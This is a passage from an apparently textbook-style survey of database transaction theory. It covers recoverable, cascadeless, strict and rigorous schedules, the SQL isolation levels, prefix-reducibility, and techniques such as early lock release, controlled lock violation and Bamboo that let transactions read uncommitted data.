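Suppose T2 reads from T1, T3 from T2, and so on up to T20. T20 needs only one commit dependency, on T19, but T19 is waiting for T18, and so on down the chain, so all the later transactions are waiting for T1. If T1 takes ten minutes and each of the others takes a second, T20 may finish its work and then wait nearly ten minutes to commit. Once T1 commits, the rest can commit in quick succession, each allowing the next to commit.

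T20 must also abort if any of the other nineteen transactions aborts. If each of the twenty has an independent 2% chance of failing on its own, T20 has only a 67% chance of committing (0.98²⁰).

Yoo and colleagues observed the waiting problem in a standard benchmark that simulates order processing. Short payment transactions queued behind long order transactions because both update the same few records, and the waits grew as chains of dependent transactions lengthened. Some of these dependencies were false. A payment changes the running total in a district's record and an order changes the next order number, so neither uses the value the other changes, but a system that tracks whole records treats the two as dependent. A version of RCC that tracks individual columns cut the time spent waiting to commit by 88%.

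### Recoverable is not the same as serializable

Neither property implies the other. The following schedule is serializable but not recoverable:

w1[x] r2[x] c2 c1

The conflict graph has a single arrow, from T1 to T2, so the result is the same as running T1 and then T2. But T2 committed before its source. The next schedule is recoverable but not serializable:

r1[x] r2[x] w1[x] w2[x] c1 c2

Both transactions read the initial value of x, so neither has read from the other and they can commit in any order. T1's write is lost, as the $100,000 deposit was when two customers paid into one account at the same time. The graph has an arrow from T1 to T2 because r1[x] comes before w2[x], and an arrow from T2 to T1 because r2[x] comes before w1[x].

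The two tests look at different things. Once all the transactions have committed, the graph depends only on the order of their reads and writes, and moving a commit earlier or later does not change it. Recoverability depends on where the commits fall, and the only reads and writes it takes into account are those that settle who read from whom. It therefore misses some bad reads even of uncommitted data:

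w1[x] r2[x] w1[x] c1 c2

T2 read a value that T1 later overwrote. T1 committed before T2, so the schedule is recoverable, but T2 could not have read that value in any serial run. RCC aborts T2 here, as it would if T1 had aborted.

Commit order can also enforce serializability. Under a rule called commitment ordering, whenever two committed transactions conflict, the one whose operation came first must also have committed first. A cycle in the graph would then require some transaction to commit before itself, so there are no cycles. The drawback, as Yoo and colleagues point out, is that a writer has to wait for every earlier reader of the item it changes. The rule also does not guarantee recoverability. The credit-limit schedule satisfies the rule because only T2 commits, so there is no pair of committed transactions to put in order.

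### A crash at any moment

A crash can come after any operation, and recovery then leaves only the committed part of the prefix (the schedule up to the crash), so a correctness condition has to hold for that part too. *Serializability Theory* calls a property prefix commit-closed if, whenever a schedule has it, the committed part of every prefix also has it.

Recoverability passes this test, as serializability does. If a recoverable schedule is cut off at any point and T2 has already committed after reading from T1, then T1 has committed too, because recoverability requires T1 to commit first. Recovery therefore never keeps a transaction while undoing one it read from.

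The schedule w1[x] r2[x] c2 c1 is unsafe because a crash just after c2 would keep T2 and remove T1, leaving a committed transaction that had read a value from an aborted one. If there is no crash and T1 commits, the outcome contains no aborted read in Jepsen's sense.

Some plausible conditions fail the test. The looser version of serializability compares only what each transaction read and the final value of each item. Suppose a shop keeps a product's price in two places, x and y, and three transactions each set both to the same figure, T1 to $10, T2 to $20 and T3 to $30:

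w1[x] w2[x] w2[y] c2 w1[y] c1 w3[x] w3[y] c3

At the end both prices are $30, as they would be if the three transactions had run in order. But after c1, x is $20 and y is $10, which no serial run of T1 and T2 could produce. If the system crashes there, the shop is left with two different prices. Bernstein and colleagues therefore define the looser version so that the committed part of every prefix has to pass, not just the finished schedule.

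Weikum and Vossen give a shorter example, which is both serializable and recoverable:

w1[x] w2[x] c2 c1

If the system crashes after c2, recovery has to remove T1 and keep T2. No other transaction has read from T1, so none needs to abort. But restoring the old value of x would erase T2's committed write, just as it would have erased T5's uncommitted write in the six-transaction example.

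## Cascadeless and strict schedules

Recoverability restricts when transactions commit but lets them read uncommitted values, so one abort can still force many others. *The Problem* objects that the system has to track which transactions have read from which others, and that one failure can force any number of transactions to abort. In practice, designers prevent cascades by making transactions wait earlier, before a read or a write instead of before a commit.

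### Reading only committed values

A schedule is cascadeless if transactions read only values written by committed transactions or by themselves. In symbols, if T2 reads x from T1, then c1 comes before r2[x]. The credit-limit schedule breaks this rule at r2[x], while the deposit is still open. A cascadeless scheduler holds the read back until the deposit has ended:

w1[x] a1 r2[x] w2[y] c2

T2 now reads a balance of $200 and sets the limit at $100, and the abort affects no other transaction. The system no longer needs a record of reads, because every transaction that another has read from has committed and can no longer abort.

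Cascadeless schedules still allow transactions to overwrite uncommitted data. The schedule w1[x] w2[x] c2 c1 is cascadeless because it contains no reads, but recovery cannot handle a crash just after c2.

### Restoring the old value

The usual way to undo a write is to save the value the item had just before it, called the before-image, and put that value back if the transaction aborts. *The Problem* shows how this can fail. Let x start at 1:

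w1[x, 2] w2[x, 3] a1 a2

After each abort, x should have the value it would have had if the aborted transaction had never run.

| Step | Correct value of x | What the system does | Actual value of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1[x, 2] | 2 | Saves 1, writes 2 | 2 |
| w2[x, 3] | 3 | Saves 2, writes 3 | 3 |
| a1 | 3 | Restores 1 | 1 |
| a2 | 1 | Restores 2 | 2 |

The first restoration erases the write of a transaction that is still active. The second puts back a value that an aborted transaction wrote. Nothing will remove that value, because both transactions have ended.

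Skipping the first restoration doesn't help. Suppose the system notices at a1 that T2 has overwritten x, and leaves the 3 in place. When T2 aborts, its before-image is still 2. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) describes the same dilemma. Restoring T1's before-image wipes out T2's update, but if the system doesn't restore it and T2 later aborts, T2's before-image will be wrong.

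Some other outcomes cause no trouble. If T2 aborts first, the system restores x to 2, which is correct while T1 is open, and then to 1 when T1 aborts. If T1 commits and T2 then aborts, restoring 2 is also correct. But once a scheduler has allowed w2[x], it cannot guarantee one of these outcomes, because either transaction may fail at any time.

A schedule is strict if no transaction reads or overwrites an item until the last transaction to write it has committed or aborted. In symbols, if w1[x] comes before r2[x] or w2[x], then c1 or a1 also comes before that read or write. The system can then always undo an aborted transaction's writes by restoring before-images, the values saved before each write. When T2 writes x, every earlier writer has ended, so the system saves a committed value. No other transaction can write x until T2 ends, so the saved value is still correct if T2 aborts.

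A University of Washington lecture slide marks the schedule w1[x] w2[x] a1 a2 as no longer strict just after w2[x], before either abort. No later event can make it strict again. By contrast, after a dirty read the system can still keep a schedule recoverable by delaying or aborting the reader.

### Is strictness a matter of correctness?

*The Problem* presents recoverability as necessary for reads and commits to keep their meaning, and strictness as a practical requirement that makes aborts easy to carry out. Adya (1999), in *Weak Consistency*, went further, arguing that a general definition of correctness should not forbid overwriting just because one method of recovery can't handle it. In the example, a system could leave x at 3 when T1 aborts and restore it to 1 if T2 also aborts. It would only have to record that the 2 in T2's before-image is no longer valid. Some systems keep a transaction's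 changes out of the shared database until it commits, so they have nothing to restore after an abort.

The recovery method affects which transactions can safely overlap. In *The Impact of Recovery on Concurrency Control*, Weihl (1989) compared update-in-place, which changes the stored value at once, with deferred update, which holds the changes until commit. Weihl proved that each method allows combinations of operations that the other has to forbid.

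In Weihl's model of a bank account, which refuses any withdrawal larger than the balance, the operations that can overlap depend on the recovery method. Under update-in-place, two successful withdrawals can overlap. The second succeeded on a balance that the first had reduced, so it would also have succeeded without the first. But a withdrawal that follows an uncommitted deposit may depend on that deposit, so it has to wait. Under deferred update, each transaction reads the committed balance plus its own changes. Two overlapping withdrawals of $80 from an account holding $100 would both succeed, so the system has to prevent withdrawals from overlapping. A withdrawal can overlap with a deposit, though, because the balance it reads doesn't include that deposit.

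Most of the theory that follows assumes that the system stores a single copy of each item and recovers by restoring before-images. Strictness is the natural rule for such a system.

### Four schedules that separate the conditions

Every strict schedule is cascadeless, and every cascadeless schedule is recoverable, but neither converse holds. *Serializability Theory* distinguishes these conditions using four schedules, H7 to H10, of the same two transactions. T1 writes x, y and z. T2 reads u, writes x, reads y and writes y. All four schedules begin with w1[x] w1[y] r2[u].

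| Name | How the schedule continues | Strongest condition it meets |
|---|---|---|
| H7 | w2[x] r2[y] w2[y] c2 w1[z] c1 | None |
| H8 | w2[x] r2[y] w2[y] w1[z] c1 c2 | Recoverable |
| H9 | w2[x] w1[z] c1 r2[y] w2[y] c2 | Cascadeless |
| H10 | w1[z] c1 w2[x] r2[y] w2[y] c2 | Strict |

In H7, T2 reads y from T1 and commits before T1 does. In H8, T2 commits after T1, which makes the schedule recoverable, but T2 still reads y before T1 commits. In H9, T2 waits to read y until T1 has committed, so the schedule is cascadeless, but T2 still overwrites x before T1 commits. In H10, that write also waits for T1 to commit, which makes the schedule strict. Every conflict in all four schedules points from T1 to T2, so all four are serializable and the graph test cannot distinguish them.

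Every strict schedule is cascadeless. If T2 reads x from T1 in a strict schedule, then by the definition of reading from, T1 wrote x before the read and had not aborted by then. Strictness requires T1 to have ended before the read, so T1 must have committed before it. The converse is false, because H9 is cascadeless but not strict.

If T2 reads x from T1 in a cascadeless schedule and later commits, T1 committed before the read. T2 commits after all its reads, so c1 comes before c2. Every cascadeless schedule is therefore recoverable, but H8 shows that some recoverable schedules are not cascadeless.

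### Rigorous schedules

Strictness does not guarantee serializability. This schedule is strict:

r1[x] r2[x] w1[x] c1 w2[x] c2

T1 commits before T2 overwrites x, and no transaction reads x after a write. The bank still lost the $100,000 deposit into an account holding $1,000 this way. Nothing aborted, so no recovery method could help. T2 read a committed value that was out of date by the time T2 used it.

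Rigorous schedules prevent this by protecting reads as well as writes. A schedule is rigorous if it is strict and no transaction overwrites an item until every other transaction that has read it has committed or aborted. In symbols, the second condition is that if r1[x] comes before w2[x], then c1 or a1 also comes before w2[x].

With the two deposits, neither transaction can now write x until the other ends, so they deadlock and the system aborts one of them, say T2. T1 writes $101,000 and commits. When T2 runs again, it reads $101,000 and writes $101,100.

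Each condition makes more operations wait for an open transaction T1:

| Condition | What has to wait until T1 ends |
|---|---|
| Recoverable | The commit of any transaction that read from T1 |
| Cascadeless | Reading a value T1 wrote |
| Strict | Reading or overwriting an item T1 wrote |
| Rigorous | The same, plus overwriting an item T1 has read |

Some of the extra waiting is unnecessary. Weikum and Vossen extend the rigorous schedule H10 with a third transaction, T3, which overwrites u and commits after T2 has read u but before T2 commits. The longer schedule is still strict and serializable, in the order T1, T2, T3, and no transaction has read a wrong value. It is not rigorous, however, so a rigorous scheduler would have made T3 wait.

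In a rigorous schedule, the order of commits gives the serial order. If an operation of T1 conflicts with a later one of T2, T1 must have ended before the later one ran, so every arrow in the conflict graph runs from an earlier commit to a later one. This rules out cycles, as commitment ordering does, but rigorousness also guarantees recoverability.

Breitbart, Georgakopoulos and colleagues (1991) introduced rigorous scheduling in *On rigorous transaction scheduling* for transactions that span several independent databases. Each database's schedule may be serializable even when the databases order the transactions differently. If database A puts T1 before T2 and database B puts T2 before T1, no overall serial order exists, and neither database can detect the problem from its own schedule.

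If both databases are rigorous, a coordinator can prevent the disagreement by waiting until a transaction has finished its work everywhere before committing it anywhere. If T1 came first in A, then T1 committed there before T2 had finished its work, and so before T2 committed anywhere. T2 therefore can't have come first in B, because that would require T2 to have committed before T1 committed anywhere. Breitbart and colleagues proved that several earlier designs for such systems guaranteed serializability overall only if every participating database was rigorous.

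### Holding locks to the end

Plain two-phase locking allows H9 because T1 can release x once it has locked z, and T2 can then overwrite x while T1 is still working on z. Strict two-phase locking also requires a transaction to hold its exclusive (write) locks until it ends. If the transaction aborts, the system must restore the old values before releasing the locks, or another transaction could read a value that is about to be undone.

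Weikum and Vossen state that every schedule this protocol produces is both serializable and strict. A stronger variant also holds share locks until the transaction ends, and it produces all the rigorous schedules and no others. It is also simpler to run, because a share lock can be safely released early only after the transaction's last lock request, which the system usually can't identify.

Keeping exclusive locks also makes rollback simple. The aborting transaction already holds a lock on every item it has to restore, so the rollback doesn't wait for other transactions and can't deadlock.

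A scheduler that holds exclusive locks until the transaction ends but holds each share lock only during the read is still strict. However, it is no longer two-phase, and it allows the lost deposit. This is degree 2 in the scheme that Gray and colleagues proposed in 1976, and *The Problem* equates degree 2 with strictness in a footnote.

### Reading an older version

Readers do not have to wait if the system keeps several versions of each item. A write creates a new version, and the system gives other transactions the last committed version until the writer commits. If the writer aborts, the system discards the new version.

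In the credit-limit example, T2 tries to read the balance while the $5,000 deposit is uncommitted. With locks, T2 waits, and if the deposit then commits, T2 reads $5,200 and sets a limit of $2,600. With versions, T2 reads $200 immediately and sets a limit of $100. That limit is correct if the deposit aborts. If the deposit commits, the limit still matches a valid serial order in which T2 runs just before the deposit.

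Berenson and colleagues defined a widely used scheme of this kind, snapshot isolation. A transaction reads the database as it stood when the transaction started, plus its own changes, and never has to wait to read as long as the system still has the old versions. Under snapshot isolation, the program that printed $300 halfway through a transfer would find $200 in each account and print $400.

Snapshot isolation prevents lost updates with a rule called "first-committer-wins". When a transaction is ready to commit, the system checks whether another transaction has written any of the same items and committed since this one started. If so, the transaction trying to commit is aborted. In the two-deposit example, T1 commits first and T2 has to start again. Berenson and colleagues expected the rule to work badly for a long transaction that updates the same items as many short ones, since it is unlikely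 to be the first to commit a change to every item.

The rule checks only writes, so it misses conflicts in which each transaction reads what the other writes. Suppose a couple has two accounts with $50 in each, and the bank lets either balance go negative as long as the sum does not. T1 withdraws $90 from the first account and T2 withdraws $90 from the second. Each transaction reads a total of $100 from its snapshot, so each withdrawal appears to be allowed. They write different items, so both commit, and the couple owes the bank $80. Berenson and colleagues call this write skew. Neither transaction read uncommitted data, and aborting either one would not have affected the other.

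Oracle's Read Consistency scheme gives each SQL statement the values committed by the time that statement starts, and locks the rows a transaction writes. A program that reads a balance in one statement and writes a new one in a later statement can still overwrite an update that another transaction commits between the two. Keeping versions prevents cascades in both schemes, but serializability depends on what else the system checks.

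### The SQL isolation levels

Programmers usually choose among these conditions by setting an isolation level. The 1992 SQL standard defined four levels by describing phenomena that each must exclude: the dirty read, the non-repeatable read (an item changes between two reads by the same transaction) and the phantom (a new item appears that matches a search the transaction has already made). Berenson and colleagues found these descriptions ambiguous and incomplete.

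The standard describes a dirty read as T2 reading an item that T1 has modified but not yet committed, and notes that if T1 then rolls back, T2 has read something that never existed. A narrow reading of this forbids only aborted reads, in which T1 aborts and T2 commits, whereas a broad reading forbids T2 from reading the item at all while T1 is open. The narrow reading would allow the schedule that prints $300, since both its transactions commit. Berenson and colleagues therefore argued that the broad reading must be the intended one, and they treated the other two phenomena the same way.

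The omission was the dirty write, in which T2 overwrites an item that T1 has written before T1 commits or aborts. Dirty writes make before-images unreliable for undo. They can also leave two items inconsistent when nothing aborts, as in the schedule where a shop ended up with two different prices for one product. Even the weakest locking systems hold write locks until the transaction ends, because recovery would otherwise fail. Berenson and colleagues recommended that every isolation level forbid dirty writes.

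With these corrections, the levels closely match the conditions on schedules. The table applies when all transactions run at the same level and the system stores one version of each item.

| Level | What it adds to the level above, while T1 is open | Resulting schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Read Uncommitted | T2 may not overwrite what T1 wrote | Possibly unrecoverable |
| Read Committed | T2 may not read what T1 wrote | Strict |
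| Repeatable Read | T2 may not overwrite what T1 has read | Rigorous for single items |
| Serializable | T2 may not change which items match a search T1 has made | Rigorous for searches too |

The last row covers reads by search condition, which the notation leaves out. Suppose T1 lists a company's active employees. T2 then adds a new employee, raises the stored headcount by one and commits. When T1 reads the headcount, the number doesn't match its list. T2 has overwritten no item that T1 had read, because the new employee's record did not exist when T1 made its list. To prevent this, the system has to lock the search condition as well as the records found.

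Berenson and colleagues acknowledged that their corrected phenomena were locking rules in disguise. Adya objected that, as a result, the definitions forbid harmless schedules that other kinds of system produce. Take a transfer that has written both balances but not committed, and let T2 add them up:

r1[x] w1[x] r1[y] w1[y] r2[x] r2[y] c1 c2

Both of T2's reads are dirty. The total is nevertheless correct, and T2 commits after T1, so the schedule is serializable and recoverable.

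Adya's replacement for Read Committed constrains only transactions that commit. A committed transaction must not have read a value from an aborted transaction, or a value that its writer later replaced, and information must not have flowed in a circle between committed transactions. A transaction that is still running can read uncommitted data, but recoverability then requires commit waits and cascading aborts. Adya wanted to accommodate mobile computers that stay disconnected from the server for long periods, and items so heavily used that waiting for each commit would delay many other transactions.

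"Read Committed" rules out cascading aborts under Berenson and colleagues' definition but permits them under Adya's. A developer therefore can't tell from the level's name whether a cascade can happen, and has to find out how the particular database handles uncommitted writes.

### Putting the undo steps into the schedule

Textbook theory uses separate tests for a schedule's serializability and its behaviour under aborts. Schek, Weikum and Ye (1993) proposed a single test in *Towards a Unified Theory of Concurrency Control and Recovery*. Because an abort is a series of writes that restore old values, they added those writes to the schedule and asked whether the expanded schedule is equivalent to a serial run of the committed transactions.

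Weikum and Vossen set out the procedure. Write w1⁻¹[x] for the step that undoes w1[x]. First expand the schedule:

1. Replace each abort with the undo steps for that transaction's writes, latest first, followed by a commit.
2. Treat every transaction that is still open as if it aborted at the end, undoing all their writes in reverse order.

Then simplify it with three rules:

1. Swap two neighbouring operations if they do not conflict.
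2. Delete a write and its undo step if nothing stands between them.
3. Delete any read by a transaction that aborted or never finished.

The schedule is reducible if these rules can turn it into a serial one. It is prefix-reducible if every prefix of it is reducible, which is necessary because a crash can happen at any point.

Take the example with two overwrites, but let T2 abort first. The schedule w1[x] w2[x] a2 a1 expands to:

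w1[x] w2[x] w2⁻¹[x] c2 w1⁻¹[x] c1

T2's write and its undo step are neighbours, so both go. Moving c2 out of the way brings T1's pair together, and they go too. Only the two commits remain, which is correct, since neither transaction should have had any effect. In the original order, a1 a2, the expansion is:

w1[x] w2[x] w1⁻¹[x] c1 w2⁻¹[x] c2

T2's write comes between T1's write and its undo step, and T1's undo step comes between T2's write and its undo step. All four operations write x, so none can move past another, and the reduction cannot continue. This is the case in which restoring before-images left x at 2.

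Strictness forbids w2[x] here however the transactions end. Prefix-reducibility accepts half of the possible endings:

| Ending after w1[x] w2[x] | Prefix-reducible? | What happens with before-images |
|---|---|---|
| c1 c2 | Yes | Nothing to undo |
| c1 a2 | Yes | Restores T1's committed value |
| a2 c1 | Yes | Restores T1's value, which then commits |
| a2 a1 | Yes | Restores T1's value, then the original |
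| a1 a2 | No | Leaves T1's value behind |
| a1 c2 | No | Erases the value T2 commits |
| c2 a1 | No | Erases T2's committed value |
| c2 c1 | No | A crash between the commits would erase T2's value |

In the accepted endings, if T2 has overwritten an uncommitted write by T1, T2 commits only after T1 commits, and if T1 aborts, T2 aborts first. Weikum and Vossen call a recoverable schedule log recoverable if it also obeys this rule, and prove that a schedule is prefix-reducible exactly when it is serializable and log recoverable. Every serializable and strict schedule is therefore prefix-reducible, but so are many schedules with dirty reads and dirty writes, such as H8.

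Accepting these schedules brings cascades back and adds a new kind. Under log recoverability, a transaction that has overwritten T1's value of x must abort when T1 does, even if it never read that value, because the system could not otherwise restore x. Weikum and Vossen's scheduler already makes such a transaction wait before committing. It also aborts every transaction that has read or overwritten another's writes before it aborts the transaction that made them. Schek and colleagues' theory initially lacked efficient protocols for accepting prefix-reducible schedules, and Alonso, Agrawal and El Abbadi (1993) extended the theory to try to provide them.

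The approach is more useful for operations richer than reads and writes. Suppose T2 deposits $50 in an account, T1 deposits $30 in the same account and commits, and T2 then aborts. As with the museum's visitor count, the undo step subtracts $50 instead of restoring the old value, so it commutes with T1's deposit. Moving the undo step before T1's deposit puts it next to T2's deposit, where the two cancel, so the schedule is reducible. A system that restored the old record would have to make T1 wait.

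For ordinary reads and writes, Weikum and Vossen still recommend strictness, the simpler rule. They judge it the most practical of the conditions that guarantee correct recovery when combined with serializability, and they call strict two-phase locking "the method of choice".

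## What waiting for commit costs, and systems that read early

Under strict two-phase locking, once a transaction has written an item, every other transaction that needs the item must wait until the writer has finished committing. Usually no other transaction needs it in the meantime, so the rule causes no delay. Delays occur on hot items, the few records that a large share of transactions use, such as a running total or the counter that supplies the next invoice number.

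If each transaction holds its write lock on a hot item for 10 ms, at most 100 transactions a second can update the item, however many processors the machine has. If each one releases the lock after 2 ms instead, the limit rises to 500. Delays build up well before the update rate reaches the limit. When 90 transactions a second arrive at random, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 45 ms for the 10 ms lock and about 0.2 ms for the 2 ms lock.

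For most of those 10 ms, the transaction may be doing no work. Graefe, Lillibridge and colleagues (2013), in *Controlled Lock Violation*, estimate that a simple transaction of 40,000 instructions runs in about 0.01 ms. Before the transaction can commit, the system must save a commit record to the log, which takes about 0.1 ms on flash storage and up to 10 ms on a pair of disks. A transaction that locks an item at the start therefore keeps it locked for roughly ten to a thousand times as long as the work takes. Strict locking also prevents transactions on the same hot item from sharing log writes. One write can save many commit records, but each of these transactions must wait until the previous one's record has been saved, so the records are written one at a time.

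Locks that protect reads can slow a system just as much. Larson and colleagues ran 24 transactions at a time, most of them short updates, on a table of ten million records. When they replaced one of the updates with a long read-only transaction covering a tenth of the table, update throughput fell by 75% under locking but by only 5% in their two designs that keep several versions of each record. When all the transactions were short and rarely touched the same records, few had to wait for locks, and locking was the fastest method, at about 2.1 million transactions a second against 1.4 million for the faster of the two multiversion designs.

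### Finished writers and running writers

A system can shorten the queue by letting transactions read a value before its writer commits. This is riskier while the writer is still running, because it may abort after a deadlock, a failed check, a cancelled order or a bug. Once the writer has finished its work and is waiting only for the log write, almost nothing except a crash can make it abort.

In either case the reader takes on a commit dependency, so the schedule stays recoverable. The reader will almost never lose its work if the writer has finished executing but not yet committed, but there is a real risk if the writer is still running.

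### Early lock release

With early lock release, a transaction writes its commit record to the log buffer, an area of main memory, and releases its locks before the system copies the buffer to disk. The system doesn't tell the user that the transaction has committed until the record is on disk, so a reported commit is as durable as before. Graefe and colleagues trace the idea to a 1984 paper by DeWitt and colleagues on main-memory databases.

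Log order enforces most commit dependencies automatically. If T2 reads T1's value, T2's commit record enters the buffer after T1's, and the system saves the records in that order. A crash can lose both transactions or only T2, but it can't lose T1 and keep T2.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and EPFL built early lock release into Shore-MT, an experimental database system. On TPC-B, a benchmark of simple transactions that often conflict, throughput rose as much as 30-fold when a log write took 10 ms and 3-fold when it took 0.1 ms.

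Their version had a bug, however. A read-only transaction has no commit record, so it could finish without waiting for the log to reach the disk. Suppose T1 changes a record from 10 to 11, puts its commit record in the buffer and releases its locks. T2 reads 11, reports it to a user and finishes. If the machine crashes before T1's commit record reaches the disk, recovery restores the 10, although the user has already been told 11.

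Graefe and colleagues show that the same bug can corrupt stored data. Suppose T2 copies the 11 into a second database with faster storage. T2 wrote nothing in the first database, so it has no commit record to wait for there, and it can commit in the second database before T1's commit record is safe. If the first database crashes at that point, the original goes back to 10 but the copy is still 11.

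A later design fixed this by tagging each released lock with the log position of the writer's commit record. Any transaction that then locks the same item can't commit until the system has saved the log up to that position. The tags also needed a fix, because databases use many kinds of lock and a simple tag doesn't record which kind it replaced.

### Controlled lock violation

Graefe and colleagues proposed keeping the locks and letting other transactions ignore them. Once T1's commit record is in the log buffer, T2 may take a conflicting lock on the same item. If T1's lock allowed it to write, T2 records the log position of T1's commit record and can't commit until the system has saved the log through that position. If T1 only read the item, T2 doesn't have to wait. The system can tell which case applies because T1's original locks are still in place.

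They tested the method in Shore-MT with TPC-B on a 24-core machine, adding artificial delays to each log write. They compared it with a system that released only read locks early:

| Added delay per log write | Largest gain in throughput |
|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 2.2× |
| 0.3 ms | 4.5× |
| 1 ms | 5× |
| 10 ms | 2× |

Early lock release did about equally well, as expected, because a transaction can proceed at the same moment whether the system releases a lock or lets the transaction ignore it.

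The gain is smaller at 10 ms, even though locks are held longest there, probably because the test ran at most 48 threads (streams of work) and each thread waited for its own log write before starting another transaction. With a 10 ms wait, 48 threads can complete no more than 4,800 transactions a second, even if locks never delay them. Early reading lets transactions use the hot item without waiting for earlier ones to commit, but each transaction still has to wait for its own commit.

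If each transaction does 0.01 ms of work and a log write takes 10 ms, a chain of about 1,000 transactions could each read from the one before while the first is still waiting for the disk. If the first aborted, all the others would have to abort too. In a database with a single log, though, almost nothing except a system crash can stop a transaction that is waiting for its log write, and a crash would end every other unfinished transaction whether or not it had read from the first. Under strict locking, most of the 1,000 would not yet have touched the item.

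### When several machines must agree

If a transaction has changed data on several machines, they must all commit it or all abort it. The usual method is two-phase commit, which is unrelated to two-phase locking. First, a coordinator asks each machine whether it can commit its part. A machine that agrees records its agreement in its log and is then prepared, meaning it can no longer abort on its own. Once every machine has answered, the coordinator announces the outcome, which is commit only if all of them agreed.

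Locks held through this exchange last much longer. Graefe and colleagues cite measurements of round trips between Amazon data centres, which usually took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds but sometimes about a second, and in extreme cases about four minutes. *Lotus*, a design for databases split into partitions, reduces the waiting caused by coarse locks, but transactions that span partitions still have significant network delays, mostly from commit processing and from copying changes to backup machines.

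Graefe and colleagues calculated how long a lock would block others under each method, assuming 0.01 ms of work and ignoring the time messages take:

| Method | One log, flash | One log, disks | Two-phase commit, flash | Two-phase commit, disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold locks until commit is complete | 0.11 ms | 10.01 ms | 0.21 ms | 20.01 ms |
| Early lock release | 0.01 ms | 0.01 ms | 0.11 ms | 10.01 ms |
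| Controlled lock violation | 0.01 ms | 0.01 ms | 0.01 ms | 0.01 ms |

In two-phase commit, early lock release helps only in the second phase, whereas controlled lock violation lets other transactions in as soon as the first phase begins. The figures for controlled lock violation in this setting are calculations, because the version Graefe and colleagues tested did not cover two-phase commit. Letting transactions in early is also riskier with two-phase commit, because a machine that is ready to commit must still abort if another machine votes to abort. If such votes are common, Graefe and colleagues advise waiting until the second phase before letting other transactions ignore the locks.

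OPT, a protocol that Gupta, Haritsa and Ramamritham (1997) describe in *Revisiting Commit Processing in Distributed Database Systems*, limits a cascade of aborts to one level. Only a prepared transaction may lend its uncommitted values, and a borrower may not become prepared until the lender's outcome is known. A borrower therefore can't lend while its own loan is outstanding. If T1 has lent to T2, T3 and T4 and then aborts, those three abort as well, but no transaction has read from them, so the cascade stops there. OPT doesn't limit how many borrowers can abort with the lender.

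This safety reduces throughput somewhat. Suppose each transaction locks a hot item, works for 8 ms and then stays prepared for 10 ms. Strict locking allows one update every 18 ms, or about 56 a second. Under OPT, T2 can do its 8 ms of work while T1 is prepared, but can't become prepared until T1's outcome is known, so one update completes every 10 ms, or 100 a second. If chains of any length were allowed, T3 could start as soon as T2 finished its work, and the rate would be 125 a second. OPT's rate is a fifth lower because it keeps cascades shallow. With 0.01 ms of work and the same 10 ms spent prepared, OPT would gain almost nothing over strict locking, because a borrower can overlap only its work with the lender's wait.

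The same approach suits transactions with deadlines. *The PROMPT real-time commit protocol* (Haritsa, Ramamritham and Gupta, 2000) reports simulations of a distributed database in which a transaction is worthless once its deadline has passed. PROMPT lets transactions borrow data from others that are in their commit phase. It missed far fewer deadlines than the classical commit protocols and came close to the best result possible with this kind of lending. The researchers also tried raising a transaction's priority to match that of a more urgent one it was holding up. This brought no tangible benefit, perhaps because a higher priority does little to speed up messages and disk writes.

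### Reading while the writer is being checked

Hekaton, the main-memory engine in Microsoft's SQL Server, lets a transaction read from a writer that is preparing to commit, using commit dependencies designed by Larson and colleagues. In the optimistic version of the design, the writer still has to check that everything it read is current, and it may depend on other transactions itself. It must abort if the check fails or if one of those transactions aborts, so reading from it is riskier than reading under early lock release, but less risky than reading from a writer that is still running.

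Larson and colleagues accept this risk so that no transaction has to stop midway. When a transaction stops, the processor must switch to another, which takes several thousand instructions.

To simulate hot items, the tests used a table of 1,000 records instead of ten million. Locking reached its highest throughput with six threads and then declined, and at 24 threads the optimistic design was slightly ahead. When 80% of the transactions only read, the two multiversion designs were 63% and 73% faster than locking. These figures don't show how much early reading contributed, because keeping several versions also lets readers avoid locks. The tests also didn't make transactions wait for the log, so they left out the delay that early lock release removes.

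### Reading from a running writer

Controlled lock violation could start even before a transaction asks to commit. Graefe and colleagues describe a stored program that moves money between two accounts and then adds a line to a table of activities. Once the program starts adding the line, it won't use the accounts again unless it has to undo its changes, so other transactions could ignore its locks on them. Graefe and colleagues proposed this but did not build it. Bamboo, the protocol by Guo and colleagues, does something similar for general transactions.

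Bamboo builds on Wound-Wait, a form of locking in which every transaction has a timestamp. If an older transaction needs an item that a younger one has locked, it aborts the younger one. If a younger transaction needs an item that an older one has locked, it waits. Transactions only wait for older ones, so they can't deadlock.

Bamboo adds a step in which a transaction retires its lock on an item after its last write to that item. The next transaction can then read and change the value. As in Hekaton, a commit dependency keeps the reader from committing until the writer has committed.

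The system must identify a transaction's last write to a record. A programmer can mark it, or Bamboo can analyse the program. Where possible, the analysis moves the calculation of later record keys to an earlier point in the program, so that before retiring a lock the program can check whether it will need the same record again. If a transaction writes to the record again after retiring the lock, it must abort every transaction that read the earlier value.

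Wound-Wait suits early reading better than Wait-Die, which makes older transactions wait for younger ones. With early reading under Wait-Die, an old transaction would depend on younger ones and abort whenever they did, so it might never finish. Under Wound-Wait, a conflict never aborts the oldest transaction.

Guo and colleagues first tested transactions that update a single hot item at the start and then read random records. With only one hot item, these transactions can't cause a cascade, so the test measures only the gain from shorter waits. Bamboo was up to 19 times as fast as Wound-Wait, with the largest gains on long transactions. The gain shrank as they moved the hot item towards the end of the transaction, where strict locking holds the lock only briefly.

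Cascades appear when there are two hot items, because a younger transaction may reach the second item before an older one does. The older transaction then aborts the younger one and every transaction that has read from it. Guo and colleagues ran transactions with two hot items and 14 random reads on 32 threads. With ten operations between the hot items, Bamboo's abort rate was 72% higher than Wound-Wait's, but Bamboo was still 37% faster. In other arrangements, it was up to three times as fast.

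They also used TPC-C, the order-processing benchmark, with equal numbers of payments and orders and 1% of orders cancelled on purpose. When all the transactions used one warehouse, Bamboo was up to twice as fast as Wound-Wait if the programs ran inside the database, and up to four times as fast if they ran on another machine and sent each step over the network. Network delays make transactions take longer, so strict locking holds locks for longer.

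Bamboo helps only when transactions are queuing for locks. When requests were spread more evenly over the records, it was about 10% slower than Wound-Wait in one test because of its extra bookkeeping. A transaction can skip retiring its lock on any item, and Bamboo then behaves like Wound-Wait for that item. By default, Bamboo doesn't retire writes in the last 15% of a transaction's operations, since those locks will soon be released anyway.

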